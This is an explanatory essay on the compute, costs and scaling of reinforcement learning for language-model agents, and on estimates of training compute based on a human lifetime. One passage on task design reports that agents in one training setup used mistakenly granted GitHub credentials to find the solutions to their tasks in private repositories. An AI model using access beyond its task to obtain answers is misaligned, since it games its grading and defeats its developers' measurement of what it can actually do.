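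The remedy is asynchronous training, in which one group of GPUs runs the agents and starts a new attempt whenever an old one ends, while another group updates the network with the finished attempts. In the same 7.5 hours, synchronous training completed three updates and asynchronous training completed seven, but part of that gap came from different GPUs. After correcting for this, Du and colleagues estimated 1.9 hours per update for synchronous training and 1.0 hour for asynchronous training, which is nearly twice as fast. The drawback is that some of the experience comes from an older version of the network, though they limited the lag to one version.

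Even then, the GPUs that update the network spent 41% of their time waiting for attempts with OpenHands and 66% with Claude Code. If attempts took no time, training would be 1.7 times as fast with OpenHands and about three times as fast with Claude Code. *PEARL* (2026) found a similar imbalance with an 8-billion-weight model. Running the agents took 82% of the total time, even with four times as many GPUs as the updates had. Meituan's chips ran at about 63% of capacity because the system deliberately limited how many new attempts older versions of the model could start.

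Some teams also can't afford two groups of GPUs. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) has one group alternate between generating text and training. Once enough attempts have finished, the system stops accepting requests for more text, lets the current requests complete, updates the network, then resumes the unfinished attempts.

### What pretraining has already paid for

A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of around 100,000. Suppose the shortest fix for a bug is 20 tokens long. A network with random weights would write those tokens with a probability of about (1/100,000)^20, or 10^−100, and it would first have to find the right file. Other fixes may work too, but too few to change the result. Every attempt would score 0, so every advantage would be 0, and the weights would still be random after a billion years of training.

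If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both successes and failures is

1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8.

That is 99% when p is 0.5, 57% when p is 0.1 and 8% when p is 0.01. Pretraining brings p into the range where practice works. Qwen3.5 could solve 64% of the benchmark's bugs before Du and colleagues trained it, and tens of thousands of attempts were then enough to clearly improve it.

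Much of the gain came from good habits that the model already had. Early in the OpenHands run, the agent reread a file after changing it in 74% of attempts. By the end, it did so in 98% and looked at twice as many files before its first edit. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this more systematically, using a 14-billion-weight model trained on mathematics problems. The researchers sorted 16 answers per question by approach, before and after training. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7. After training, about one answer in eight used an approach absent from the original model's 16 answers to that question. Some of those approaches may be new, though the original model might also have produced them if given more attempts.

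How large is the saving in compute? If Alibaba pretrained this Qwen3.5 model on as much text as Qwen3, pretraining took about

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Du and colleagues' 65,000 attempts averaged roughly 67,000 tokens. At 2 FLOP per active weight to write a token and 6 to learn from it, the attempts took about 10^20 FLOP, one six-thousandth of the pretraining compute. This estimate leaves out the work of rereading earlier text. The total compute is still large, but most of it goes to pretraining, which is done once, and each new skill then takes comparatively little. Companies that train on many skills use a larger share of their compute for practice. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri,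 Madaan and colleagues, 2025).

Better pretraining also makes reinforcement learning more effective. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models that predicted text more accurately did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and that models pretrained on more text improved faster during it.

### How returns grow with compute

Khatri and colleagues, mostly at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how scores rise with practice. They trained models on mathematics problems and fitted the results to an S-shaped curve,

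R − R_0 = (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R is the success rate after compute C, R_0 the rate at the start, A the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid the compute that gives half of the possible gain, and B the steepness. With B equal to 1, a tenth of C_mid gives 9% of the possible gain, C_mid gives half, and ten times C_mid gives 91%. Another tenfold increase adds only 8% more.

The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-weight model and used it to predict the next 50,000. The results closely matched the prediction. At the August 2026 price of a B200, a chip closely related to the ones they used, that run would cost roughly $550,000.

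They also found that training recipes have different ceilings, which extra practice can't raise. For example, doing the network's last calculation in 32-bit arithmetic raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Two kinds of asynchronous training had similar ceilings, but the one with less idle time needed less compute to approach its ceiling. Model size mattered more than either of these choices. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that the larger of the two models in the study overtook the smaller with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

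*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* fits a straight line instead, with each tenfold increase in compute adding the same amount to the score. The two fits are similar in the middle of the S, where the curve is nearly straight, and Cheng and colleagues derive both as approximations to the same process. Beyond the data, their predictions differ because the straight line keeps rising while the S-curve levels off. Cheng and colleagues also found that how well early results predict later ones depends on the training problems and the skill being measured.

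All of these studies used short problems, mainly in mathematics. There is much less public evidence on agents. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* shows coding scores that keep rising with more updates, but results from one model aren't enough to establish a law.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used OpenAI's published charts to compare reinforcement learning with letting a model think for longer. He estimates that 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning produces the same gain as 100 times as much thinking. He argues that companies could afford such increases at first because they started with so little reinforcement learning, but soon won't be able to. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's estimate is based on little data and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

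### One bit at the end of a long episode

Ord also has an explanation for why practice is so expensive, which he sets out in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). It starts from how much a learner can find out from a result. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, learning whether it did conveys

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. That is one bit when success and failure are equally likely, 0.47 bits when one attempt in ten succeeds and 0.08 when one in a hundred does.

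In pretraining, the model predicts the next token and then sees the right answer. Ord estimates that each token still supplies about 3 bits of information late in pretraining, when most tokens are easy to predict. An agent practising a task may write a million tokens before it learns whether it succeeded, which gives it at most one bit. Practice therefore supplies on the order of a millionth as much information for the same compute, and the ratio gets worse as tasks get longer. Ord cites the writer Steve Newman, who pointed out that an agent practising on month-long projects would learn only one bit a month.

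The premise is right for this kind of training. Du and colleagues' 65,000 attempts can have yielded at most 65,000 bits of reward, or 8 kilobytes, about as much as 1,300 words of plain text. That was enough to raise the agent's score by six points, so the information must have been unusually useful, and Ord grants that it can be. Whether an attempt worked is nearly always relevant to the task, while much of the text on the internet is of little use. A model that already knows three ways to approach a bug needs less than two bits to learn which one works best.

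Pretraining also lets developers keep the signal from each attempt close to its maximum of one bit, by choosing tasks that the model solves about half the time. Ord points out that the signal shrinks again when they want the model to succeed 99 times in 100.

Developers can also score partial success. If 20 tests check a piece of software, the number that pass can take 21 values, so the score can carry up to 4.4 bits instead of one. Ord doubts that a model could get more than a few useful bits out of such a score. The container's own output contains much more information, since every error message is evidence of how software behaves. Du and colleagues' algorithm trains only on the tokens that the agent wrote, so it doesn't train the agent to predict those messages. A world model like Dreamer 4's does learn from that kind of data.

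One bit would be much more useful if lessons from one task helped with a thousand others, but Ord suspects that they mostly don't, and that practice produces deep but narrow skills. The results so far are mixed. After practising on mathematics, Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model solved a planning puzzle in 9.9% of attempts, up from 3.8%. But when they trained a Gemma model on the same problems, its scores on many other subjects moved in the opposite direction to Qwen's. In coding, even a change of harness can erase a gain. Du and colleagues tested KAT-Coder, another company's trained model, against the model it was built from. KAT-Coder scored 3.4 points higher when both used Claude Code, but 0.4 points lower when both used OpenHands.

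The information argument explains why practice takes so much compute, but it can't by itself explain why returns would diminish faster than in pretraining. If reinforcement learning needed a million times the compute at every stage, the curve would shift but keep the same slope. The slope changes only if each bit of information takes more compute to obtain as training goes on. This happens when attempts get longer, and in Du and colleagues' work they doubled in length within a single run.

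### Tasks that can be solved and scored

An environment for a language-model agent consists of a set of tasks, a harness and a way of grading, according to Will Brown of Prime Intellect, which runs a platform for sharing environments, in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*. Developers also have to decide which parts of a complex system to simulate in full and which to replace with a simple stand-in.

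Most candidate tasks are discarded before training. Du and colleagues started with 36,884. Simple rules on quality and variety left 22,806, and checking that each could be built and graded left 21,681. (In about 2.5% of the tasks they inspected, the grading program applied the reference solution incorrectly.) They then had a model try each remaining task four times and kept the 2,699 it solved one, two or three times, which was 7% of the original pool. This last step took about 87,000 attempts, more than the 65,000 in a training run, although three training runs used the resulting tasks.

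Screening the tasks was worthwhile because the model could learn nothing from most of the unscreened ones. It never solved 73% of them and always solved another 13%. Training on 951 screened tasks improved the agent, while training on 951 tasks picked at random from the unscreened pool left its performance unchanged.

Wrong scores are worse than no scores, because the agent learns from them. In *K2-Horizon*, engineers gave the containers a password for the code-hosting site GitHub so that they could download more. By mistake, the password also gave access to the company's private repositories, where agents found the solutions to their tasks. Du and colleagues hide each project's history while the agent works, since it may contain the real fix. Correct solutions can also be scored as failures. The LongCat report describes automatically generated environments with at least 20 tools each, where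 this can happen if carelessly added tools make the databases contradict one another. Meituan's system therefore adds a tool only after everything it depends on is in place.

Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) estimates that a company could sensibly spend about as much on building an environment as on the compute to train in it, to within a factor of ten. For a hard programming task, it estimates that compute at $10 to $1,000, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. By its estimate, a leading company could afford to spend a billion dollars on environments, which would buy ten million at $100 each (about an hour of an engineer's time) or 100,000 at $10,000 each.

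Readers of the Redwood Research essay thought the compute figure was too low. One, jsd, estimated that a single attempt costs $7.50, for 500,000 tokens at $15 per million. With five rounds of 64 attempts, a task would cost $2,400. Another commenter suggested 10,000 attempts (100 updates with 100 attempts each), but those would normally be spread over many tasks. Du and colleagues' agent attempted each task only 24 times. At $15 per million tokens, that comes to about $24 per task, near the bottom of Redwood Research's range. Those tasks were fairly short bug fixes, and $15 is a price for much larger models, so $2,400 may well be closer for the hardest tasks companies use today.

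### Must practice for month-long work take months?

The Redwood Research essay argues that better environments will keep progress on its existing trend and probably won't speed it up. It projects that, on this trend, AI systems would complete half of the self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a professional a month by about 2028. One reader asked whether the environment for a month-long task would also have to last a month, which the reader thought would make the cost astronomical.

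A task that takes a person a month may take an agent more or less time. Ord guesses that OpenAI's o3 wrote about a million tokens on tasks that took people an hour and a half. A working month is about 110 times as long. If the number of tokens grows in proportion, one attempt would use 110 million tokens, which would take 13 days to generate at 100 tokens a second and cost about $1,700 at jsd's price. Making 320 attempts at one task would cost over $500,000, and if each round of learning waited for the results, a 90-day run would have only seven rounds. An agent that needed a tenth of the tokens could finish an attempt in 31 hours, so the same run would have time for about 70 rounds. The commenter's worry is therefore justified for an agent that uses as many tokens as o3, but developers have many ways to reduce that number.

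Simulation can also shorten the waits a human worker would face. In a simulated office, the clock can jump from when the agent sends an email to when the reply arrives, as long as a program can write a believable reply. The clock can't jump ahead when the agent is waiting for an experiment with living cells or for a real customer who takes a week to decide.

Developers don't have to run every attempt from start to finish. If they can save a container's contents, they could start practice in the third week of a project. DeepSeek already logs each container's commands and their results so that interrupted attempts can resume. *KLong* cuts its attempts short because the full tasks are "prohibitively long", and carries the unfinished ones over to the next round. This keeps the GPUs busy, although the final result arrives no sooner. To help its agent keep track of long jobs, Cursor trains it to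 write summaries of its own work and continue from them (*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026)).

Training on short tasks and relying on the skill to carry over to long ones would take the least time and compute. *Composition-RL* (2026) offers some small-scale support for this. It joins short mathematics problems into longer ones, and a model that trained first on single problems and then on pairs did better than one that trained on the joined problems directly. But a pair of mathematics problems still takes only minutes, and in the coding and desktop runs with a reported duration, nearly all attempts last less than an hour. A programmer who chooses the wrong database in week one may not find out until week four. An agent that practises for an hour at a time never sees such consequences, so it can learn to avoid the mistake only if the grader can already recognise it.

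## What would a human lifetime of simulated experience cost?

A programmer who can foresee trouble in week four of a project has usually learned to do so over years of work, after a childhood of more general learning. One can estimate the compute for that much experience by multiplying the brain's computing speed by the length of a life. This gives about 10^24 FLOP, which is less than the largest language models already use in training. People disagree about how much more than this a machine would need.

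### From synapses to 10^24 FLOP

A brain doesn't do floating-point arithmetic, so we have to estimate how much arithmetic would do the same job. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts in an investigation for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, which he summarises in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. His main method counts the signals that brain cells send each other through connections called synapses. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 1 signals a second on average, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If a program needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

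Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain at any task, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. Scaling up neural networks that imitate the retina to the size of a whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP per second, while scaling up an older estimate of the retina's work by the roboticist Hans Moravec gives 10^12 to 10^15.

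Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, turned the brain's speed into a lifetime total. She allowed a billion seconds, or about 32 years, for an infant to reach peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 would make it anything from 10^22 to 10^26.

At 40% utilisation, 10^24 FLOP takes an H100 about 700,000 hours. At the 2026 prices in the first section, that costs between $1.6 million and $3.1 million, and the full range runs from about $16,000 to $310 million. At the price Cotra used in 2020, 10^24 FLOP would have cost about $10 million.

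The simulated world also has to run for those billion seconds, or 278,000 hours. A game that needs one processor core to run in real time would add about $4,000. The household robot simulator from the second section, at a little over $2 per simulated hour, would add about $600,000, and a learned world like Dreamer 4's would add between $600,000 and $1.2 million. Simulating a brain therefore costs more than simulating even a fairly detailed world for it. Time is a bigger problem, because the household simulator ran at less than a fifth of real-time speed and would need about 175 years to simulate one life.

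Companies already use far more than 10^24 FLOP to train a model. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 for its Llama 3.1 model in 2024, or about 38 lifetimes. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 in 2025, or 500 lifetimes. A cluster of 100,000 H100s performs 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours.

### Cotra's penalty and Byrnes's replies

Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model, one that could make the world economy grow ten times as fast. She thought that if a human lifetime is the right starting point, training would probably take about a thousand times the compute of a lifetime, or 10^27 FLOP. That much compute would cost $1.6 billion to $3.1 billion at today's prices and would take 100,000 H100s more than nine months.

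Her main reason was data. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, was trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years, or roughly 100 lifetimes, and was still much less useful than a person in most jobs. She estimated that OpenAI Five played for about 200 lifetimes, though OpenAI's own figure of 45,000 years would make it 1,400. A larger network also needs more experience, so one that runs on ten times the brain's computation could need 100 times as much computation to train.

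She gave two further reasons for the penalty. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had informally compared human-made devices with their natural counterparts and found that the devices typically take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to manufacture, and Cotra thought training resembled manufacture. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, language and physical objects, which a machine would have to learn or engineers would have to build in.

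Even with the penalty, Cotra gave the lifetime estimate a weight of only 5%, because it implied that companies could already have trained a transformative model or could do so for between $30 million and $1 billion. Several companies had that much money and strong reason to spend it, but none had produced such a model.

Byrnes replied in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021) by asking what would follow if human intelligence came mainly from a learning algorithm fundamentally different from today's neural networks, one that people could understand and will eventually discover. He said he didn't exactly believe these assumptions but wanted to see where they led.

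A machine with the brain's learning rule would avoid most of Cotra's objections. It would presumably need about as much experience as a brain does, so the amount of data GPT-3 needed is irrelevant. The scaling laws of present networks, which predict that a brain-sized model needs vastly more than a lifetime of data, wouldn't apply to it either. Companies haven't trained one because nobody has found that learning rule.

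Byrnes also thinks the comparison with manufacturing counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith had already converted the brain's signals into the arithmetic a chip would need, so his figure of 10^15 already includes the extra work of using chips. This is a good objection to adding a penalty for hardware, but most of Cotra's penalty is for extra experience, which Carlsmith's figure leaves out. Only the undiscovered learning rule would remove that part of the penalty. Byrnes didn't address the point about newborns' expectations in that post, though he later wrote that a small team could probably reproduce the brain's innate design by trial and error.

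He expects the true penalty to be well below 1, so that a machine would need less computation than a brain. A program that copies the brain's signals is like a laptop that multiplies two numbers by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator, which takes far longer than multiplying them directly. If 30 brain cells do nothing but send a wave of activity round a loop, a programmer who understands this can replace them with one line of code for a sine wave.

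On these assumptions, Byrnes thought it plausible, meaning more than about 25% likely, that training would cost under $10 million. The estimate is for running an algorithm whose workings nobody knows, so it can't be used to budget for any existing method.

### How long would the simulated life take?

A simulated life of a billion seconds takes 32 years if it runs in real time, no matter how many chips are used. Byrnes estimated a faster schedule from AlphaStar, whose training he took to be 10^23 FLOP in 14 days. Ten times that computation on the same hardware would take 140 days, or 12 million seconds. To fit the whole life into that time, the simulation would have to run about 80 times faster than real time.

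The 14-day figure appears to come from the early version of AlphaStar, while 10^23 FLOP fits the final version, which trained for 44 days. If so, the lifetime would take 440 days at about 26 times real time. The difference hardly matters for an estimate to the nearest power of ten, and today's chips are faster.

More importantly, AlphaStar's agents learned from many games at once. Byrnes was open to the idea that a brain-like learner could also pool experience from copies running in parallel, but a single unbroken life needs one copy running at 80 times real time. So he looked at how fast chips could pass signals around one simulated brain. Based on a comparison of communication speeds by the research group AI Impacts, the supercomputers of 2015 couldn't quite simulate a brain in real time.

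Byrnes thought this comparison was too pessimistic, because most of the brain's connections are short. If 400 chips each simulated a cube of brain about 13.5 millimetres wide, most signals would stay within one chip. He calculated that traffic between chips would be roughly a thousand times less than the AI Impacts figure for the whole brain. He also pointed out that chips are about ten million times as fast as brain cells, so even if engineers were 100,000 times worse than the brain at dividing up its work, they would still get a 100-fold speed-up.

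The memory limit from the third section gives another check. If the network needs a two-byte weight for each of 10^14 synapses, the weights fill the memory of 2,500 H100s, which can read them at most 42 times a second. Cotra guesses that a network matching human speed would need between 0.1 and 10 passes per second, so these chips could run it at between 4 and 420 times real time. At one pass per simulated second, simulating the lifetime takes nine months, and renting the chips costs about $39 million at the cheapest price above. The arithmetic alone would cost $1.6 million, but the chips spend nearly all their time reading memory. At ten passes per simulated second, the simulation takes seven and a half years.

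The learner's environment must also keep pace with it. Byrnes acknowledged that training would be slow if a learner had to control a real robot for tens of thousands of hours, one after another. He expected developers to use books, videos and virtual environments instead, with a little real-world practice at the end. Books and videos can be played at any speed, but they don't respond to what the learner does. A single copy of an interactive simulator must run at the learner's speed, and so far the simulators that reach 80 times real time are simple.

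Byrnes expected that one or two full-length training runs would be enough after many smaller experiments. He guessed that turning a newly discovered algorithm into a mature industrial system would take another three to six years.

### Could one gaming computer be enough?

Byrnes has since lowered his hardware estimate. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that, a few years after someone discovered how to build an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, a single gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run it at human speed. He kept the lower part of Carlsmith's range for the number of signals, allowed 1 FLOP per signal, and argued that a sensible program would need much less. He treated 10^14 FLOP per second as a cautious upper limit, and the graphics card performs about 8 × 10^13.

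A billion seconds at 10^14 FLOP per second is 10^23 FLOP. Renting that much compute would cost $160,000 to $310,000, and a single RTX 4090 would take more than 30 years to do the computation.

The card also needs enough memory. Byrnes first argued that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of learned information, despite its 10^14 synapses. After a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, about four times the memory of an RTX 4090. He did not change his headline odds. Most memories are dormant at any moment, so a computer may be able to keep them in slower storage.

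In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guessed that one consumer graphics card would be enough even to train such a system from scratch, with a thousandth of the compute that went into the language models of 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest of that year, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A thousandth of that would take an RTX 4090 almost a year at full speed, or cost under $10,000 on rented H100s. Spread over a billion seconds of experience, it comes to 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP per second, a quarter of the low end of Carlsmith's range. His guess can therefore be right only if there is an undiscovered learning rule and a program can run it with less arithmetic than Carlsmith's least demanding model of the brain.

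Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, made up of about 100 million similar units. He thinks they all run much the same learning algorithm, and that people have used it for farming, computing and rocketry without changing its design. Once researchers have a version of the algorithm that does anything impressive, he expects it to need no more than 30 person-years of further work to surpass people in nearly every field. Tens of thousands of groups could then afford to train one.

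He concedes that breakthroughs this large are rarely missed for years when the rewards are huge, though he points out that people also took a long time to put wheels on suitcases. The cortex shows that some efficient learning rule exists, but the rule may be hard to find and may not run on a chip with so little arithmetic. The fast development he describes would also be harder if a full training run took a year, because a small team would have few chances to learn from its mistakes.

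### Horizon length

Cotra expected developers to succeed with something closer to existing neural networks, so most of her forecast comes from a different formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the computation the model uses per second of simulated time, and P is its number of weights. A network of that size needs K × P^α examples, with central values of 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α. H is the horizon length, which is how much experience must pass before the learner gets a useful signal about whether it did well. A language model learning to predict text gets this signal after every word, while an agent learning to run a company may have to wait years.

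Her worked example is a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as people do. She assumes it takes an hour of play to tell whether a change has made the model a better learner. A model with 3 billion weights would then need about 65 billion hours of play, or more than 7 million years. At 10^11 FLOP per simulated second, training would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost $200 million in 2020. If one second of play were enough to judge each change, training would take 3,600 times less experience and compute.

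For a transformative model, she assumed a network that used ten times as much computation as the brain. She was very uncertain about H, so she spread her probability across a range of values.

| Estimate | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a human life, with the thousandfold penalty | 10^27 (10^28 after discounting runs that were already affordable) | 5% |
| Short horizon | typically half a minute | 10^31 | 20% |
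| Genome | a horizon of years, but only as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | typically 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | typically a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | the work of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that even the evolution estimate is too low. The compute for the short-horizon median alone would cost $16 trillion or more at current prices. These figures are for 2020 algorithms, and Cotra expected later algorithms to need less compute.

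She took the long horizons seriously because a transformative model would have to pick up new skills as efficiently as a person, and she doubted that engineers could write a learning rule that good by hand. Training would have to find one by rewarding models that learn better. Evolution did this over generations that lasted months or years, so it might take about that long to tell which of two similar models learns better.

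Developers may be able to shorten the wait by having human judges reward an agent for steps that usually lead to good results, much as parents praise a child for brushing her teeth without waiting decades to see whether they stay healthy. Some long-term skills may also be simple enough to learn from few examples. In Cotra's illustration, an agent has to learn to control a complicated body and then walk left for 10,000 steps to collect a reward. The agent spends nearly all its practice learning to walk and needs very little more to learn to keep going left.

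Even a small share of long tasks can greatly raise the average. If 1% of the training examples take a year each, the average is at least 3.7 days. Cotra also tried a model in which a fixed share of examples has the shortest horizon, one second, the same share of the remainder has a horizon ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

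Long horizons increase wall-clock time as well as compute. Cotra imagines a model spending a few simulated years on a theorem or a novel in perhaps a few hours of real time, and expects this to require thousands of passes through the network per second. In the third section's example, communication between chips limited a large network to 500 passes per second, however many chips it used. Training on the long horizons in her estimate would therefore require faster hardware as well as more of it, or a way to learn before each episode ends.

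### Do bigger networks need less experience?

The law for the number of examples in Cotra's formula comes mainly from networks that don't act in a world. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) measured a similar law for agents.

Game scores make an awkward measure for this. In StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent needs some skill in aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10, but not much more to score 20. The team therefore measured a policy by the least compute that any size of network in the same family needs to reach its score. They call this intrinsic performance, I, and found that it follows

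I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E).

N is the number of weights in the network, and E is the number of environment steps it has trained on. The constants N_c and E_c set the scale for a given task, while α_N and α_E determine how quickly the agent improves as the network or its experience grows. The exponent β is given by 1/β = 1/α_N + 1/α_E. The first term on the right is the shortfall from too small a network, and the second is the shortfall from too little experience. As the network becomes very large, the first term approaches zero and only more experience helps.

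Hilton and colleagues tested the law on three games from Procgen, a set of simple video games with many generated levels. They trained networks from 1/64 to 8 times the usual size, for 200 million steps each. They also trained networks on a one-against-one version of Dota 2, for 13.6 to 82.6 billion steps. The law fitted the results well once they left out the earliest part of training.

In Dota 2, the best network size for a given amount of compute grew with compute to the power 0.76. With 1,000 times the compute, a developer should therefore use a network about 190 times as large and train it for only about five times as many steps. The exponent was between 0.40 and 0.65 for the Procgen games and is about 0.5 for language models. The team doesn't trust the precise values, partly because they didn't tune the training separately for each compute budget.

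Hilton and colleagues then used the law to predict how an infinitely large network would learn StarPilot. Such a network would match their largest network's final score with about half as much experience. But to reach a score of about 20, it would still need 18 million steps, around 10,000 times as many as a person needs when the game is slowed to three frames a second. For Dota 2, they estimated that an infinitely large network would need 100 to 1,000 times as much experience as a person.

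So larger networks alone don't bring these agents' data needs anywhere near those of humans. This prediction extends well beyond the networks the team trained. The team also doesn't consider the comparison with humans fair, because people already know how to recognise objects when they first play StarPilot, and they expect the gap to be smaller for pretrained models. On Atari, changes to the learning method cut the experience needed about 500-fold, which suggests that a better method can reduce data needs far more than a bigger network trained with the old one.

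To isolate the effect of horizon length, the team used a task in which the agent sees a handwritten digit, names it and learns at once whether it was right. They set the training algorithm to give part of the credit for each reward to earlier answers, even though those answers had no effect on it. A setting h controls how far back the credit goes, from 1 answer to 256, through the discount factor γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1).

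The misplaced credit adds noise to the gradient, and averaging out the noise takes more experience. The steps needed to reach 99% accuracy grew roughly as

steps = a + b × h,

where a is the experience that the task needs anyway and b the extra for each step of horizon. Once h is large, doubling it nearly doubles the experience, as in Cotra's formula. This is useful support, but a year of decisions at one per second is 31 million steps, and the test stopped at 256. The agent's answers also didn't affect which digit came next, so it had nothing to plan or explore.

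The constants are a bigger worry for Cotra's forecast than the exponents. A network of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training to play Dota 2 as to name digits with immediate credit, although the exponents were similar. An error of that size would shift her estimate by about as much as lengthening the horizon from half a minute to nine hours.

The team also accounted for the compute needed to simulate the world. If each step of the world takes as much compute as running a network with N_e weights, the total compute is proportional to (N + N_e) × E. When the world takes a lot of compute, a tiny network barely reduces the compute per step and needs more steps, so it is usually wasteful to use a network that takes much less compute to run than its world.

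### Repeating evolution

At the other extreme, Cotra asked how much computation it took to evolve the human brain from the first animals with neurons. She assumed that the typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm, whose nervous system she put at 10,000 FLOP per second. With 10^21 animals alive at a time, for 10^16 seconds, the total is

10^4 × 10^21 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP.

At the lowest price above, this would cost more than a billion years of the world's current economic output.

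The total covers only nervous systems. Cotra doesn't include the animals' bodies, their food or the weather, though she mentions that simulating the DNA of the simplest ancestors might take more computation than simulating their neurons. Simulating a human brain takes more computation than simulating a house, but almost any simulated world would take more than a worm's brain. If each worm's surroundings took only 10^7 FLOP per second, the total would rise a thousandfold, to 10^44 FLOP.

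A designer could also improve on evolution by using fewer animals and testing them in ways that depend less on luck. Natural populations were as large as their food supply allowed, and survival was often a matter of chance. Cotra thought it about 90% likely that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough. She pointed out that AlphaStar's training used less computation than evolution did in a second, yet its abilities went far beyond those of the earliest animals with neurons.

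### The models of 2025 and 2026

When Cotra wrote, no model had clearly learned a new skill that takes a person several minutes to pick up, such as an unfamiliar video game. GPT-6 Astra has now done this in the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI hasn't published Astra's training compute, so nobody can closely check her figure of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, but models trained with that much compute were common by 2025. The games take people under ten minutes rather than an hour. Judging by published training methods, models like Astra learn mostly from predicting text and from tasks that last less than an hour, which favours her shorter horizons over the year-long ones.

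The result is also some evidence against Byrnes's view. He wrote in 2023 that people's main advantage over AI was figuring out how to do unfamiliar tasks. For short puzzles, that advantage has shrunk or disappeared. He still expects that language models will never found and run a large company without human help, and his claim about training with little compute concerns a different kind of algorithm, so results from existing models don't test it.

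With present methods, a human lifetime's worth of computation is clearly too little. Developers have used hundreds of times that much on a single model, with better algorithms than those of 2020, and no model has made the economy grow ten times as fast. The higher estimates, however, look too high. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with foreseeing the gains from larger models, but considers her central date for human-level AI, in the 2050s, no longer plausible. It puts current forecasts mostly between the late 2020s and the 2040s. If those forecasts are right, the compute required is probably well below her medium- and long-horizon medians.

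The evolution estimate looks even more excessive, since today's models write software and learn new games with about 10^−15 of the compute it assumes. But these models learned from text by people whose brains had already evolved and whose ancestors had already invented writing and mathematics. Evolution had no such text to learn from, and neither would agents in a closed simulation.

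## What does a population of large models cost to run, and when would one be needed?

Agents in a closed simulation, a simulated world without modern human text, would have to learn from that world and from each other. If they need company, someone has to run a whole population of large models, possibly for years. For language models, the bill is

cost = agents × hours × tokens per hour × price per token.

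### Fifty tokens a second

Suppose an agent writes 50 tokens a second without a break, or 180,000 an hour. At $20 per million tokens, running it costs $3.60 an hour. A thousand such agents running for 20 years would cost about $630 million.

The $20 is a round figure between the list prices of several well-known models. *TraceBench* (2026), a test of agents that look for causes in recorded measurements, gives the output prices of the four models below. The other columns are calculated from those prices.

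| Model | Output price per million tokens | One agent for an hour | 1,000 agents for 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | $1.20 | $0.22 | $38 million |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $12 | $2.16 | $380 million |
| Round figure | $20 | $3.60 | $630 million |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $25 | $4.50 | $790 million |
| GPT-5.5 | $30 | $5.40 | $950 million |

These totals leave out the tokens the agents read. A language model must reread the record of its situation before each action. An agent that writes 500 tokens per action acts every ten seconds, or 360 times an hour. If its record is 20,000 tokens long (an invented but modest length), it reads 7.2 million tokens an hour, 40 times as many as it writes. At Claude Opus 4.6's input price of $5 per million tokens, that reading would cost $36 an hour.

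Providers charge much less for text cached from an earlier request, $0.50 per million tokens for this model. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents on computer tasks for simulated users, 68% of the agents' input came from the cache. At that share, reading costs about $14 an hour per agent, three times as much as writing, and the 1,000 agents cost about $3.2 billion over 20 years.

The prices also exclude further training. An agent can keep notes, but its weights stay the same. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, so training on everything the agents write would roughly quadruple the arithmetic spent on that text.

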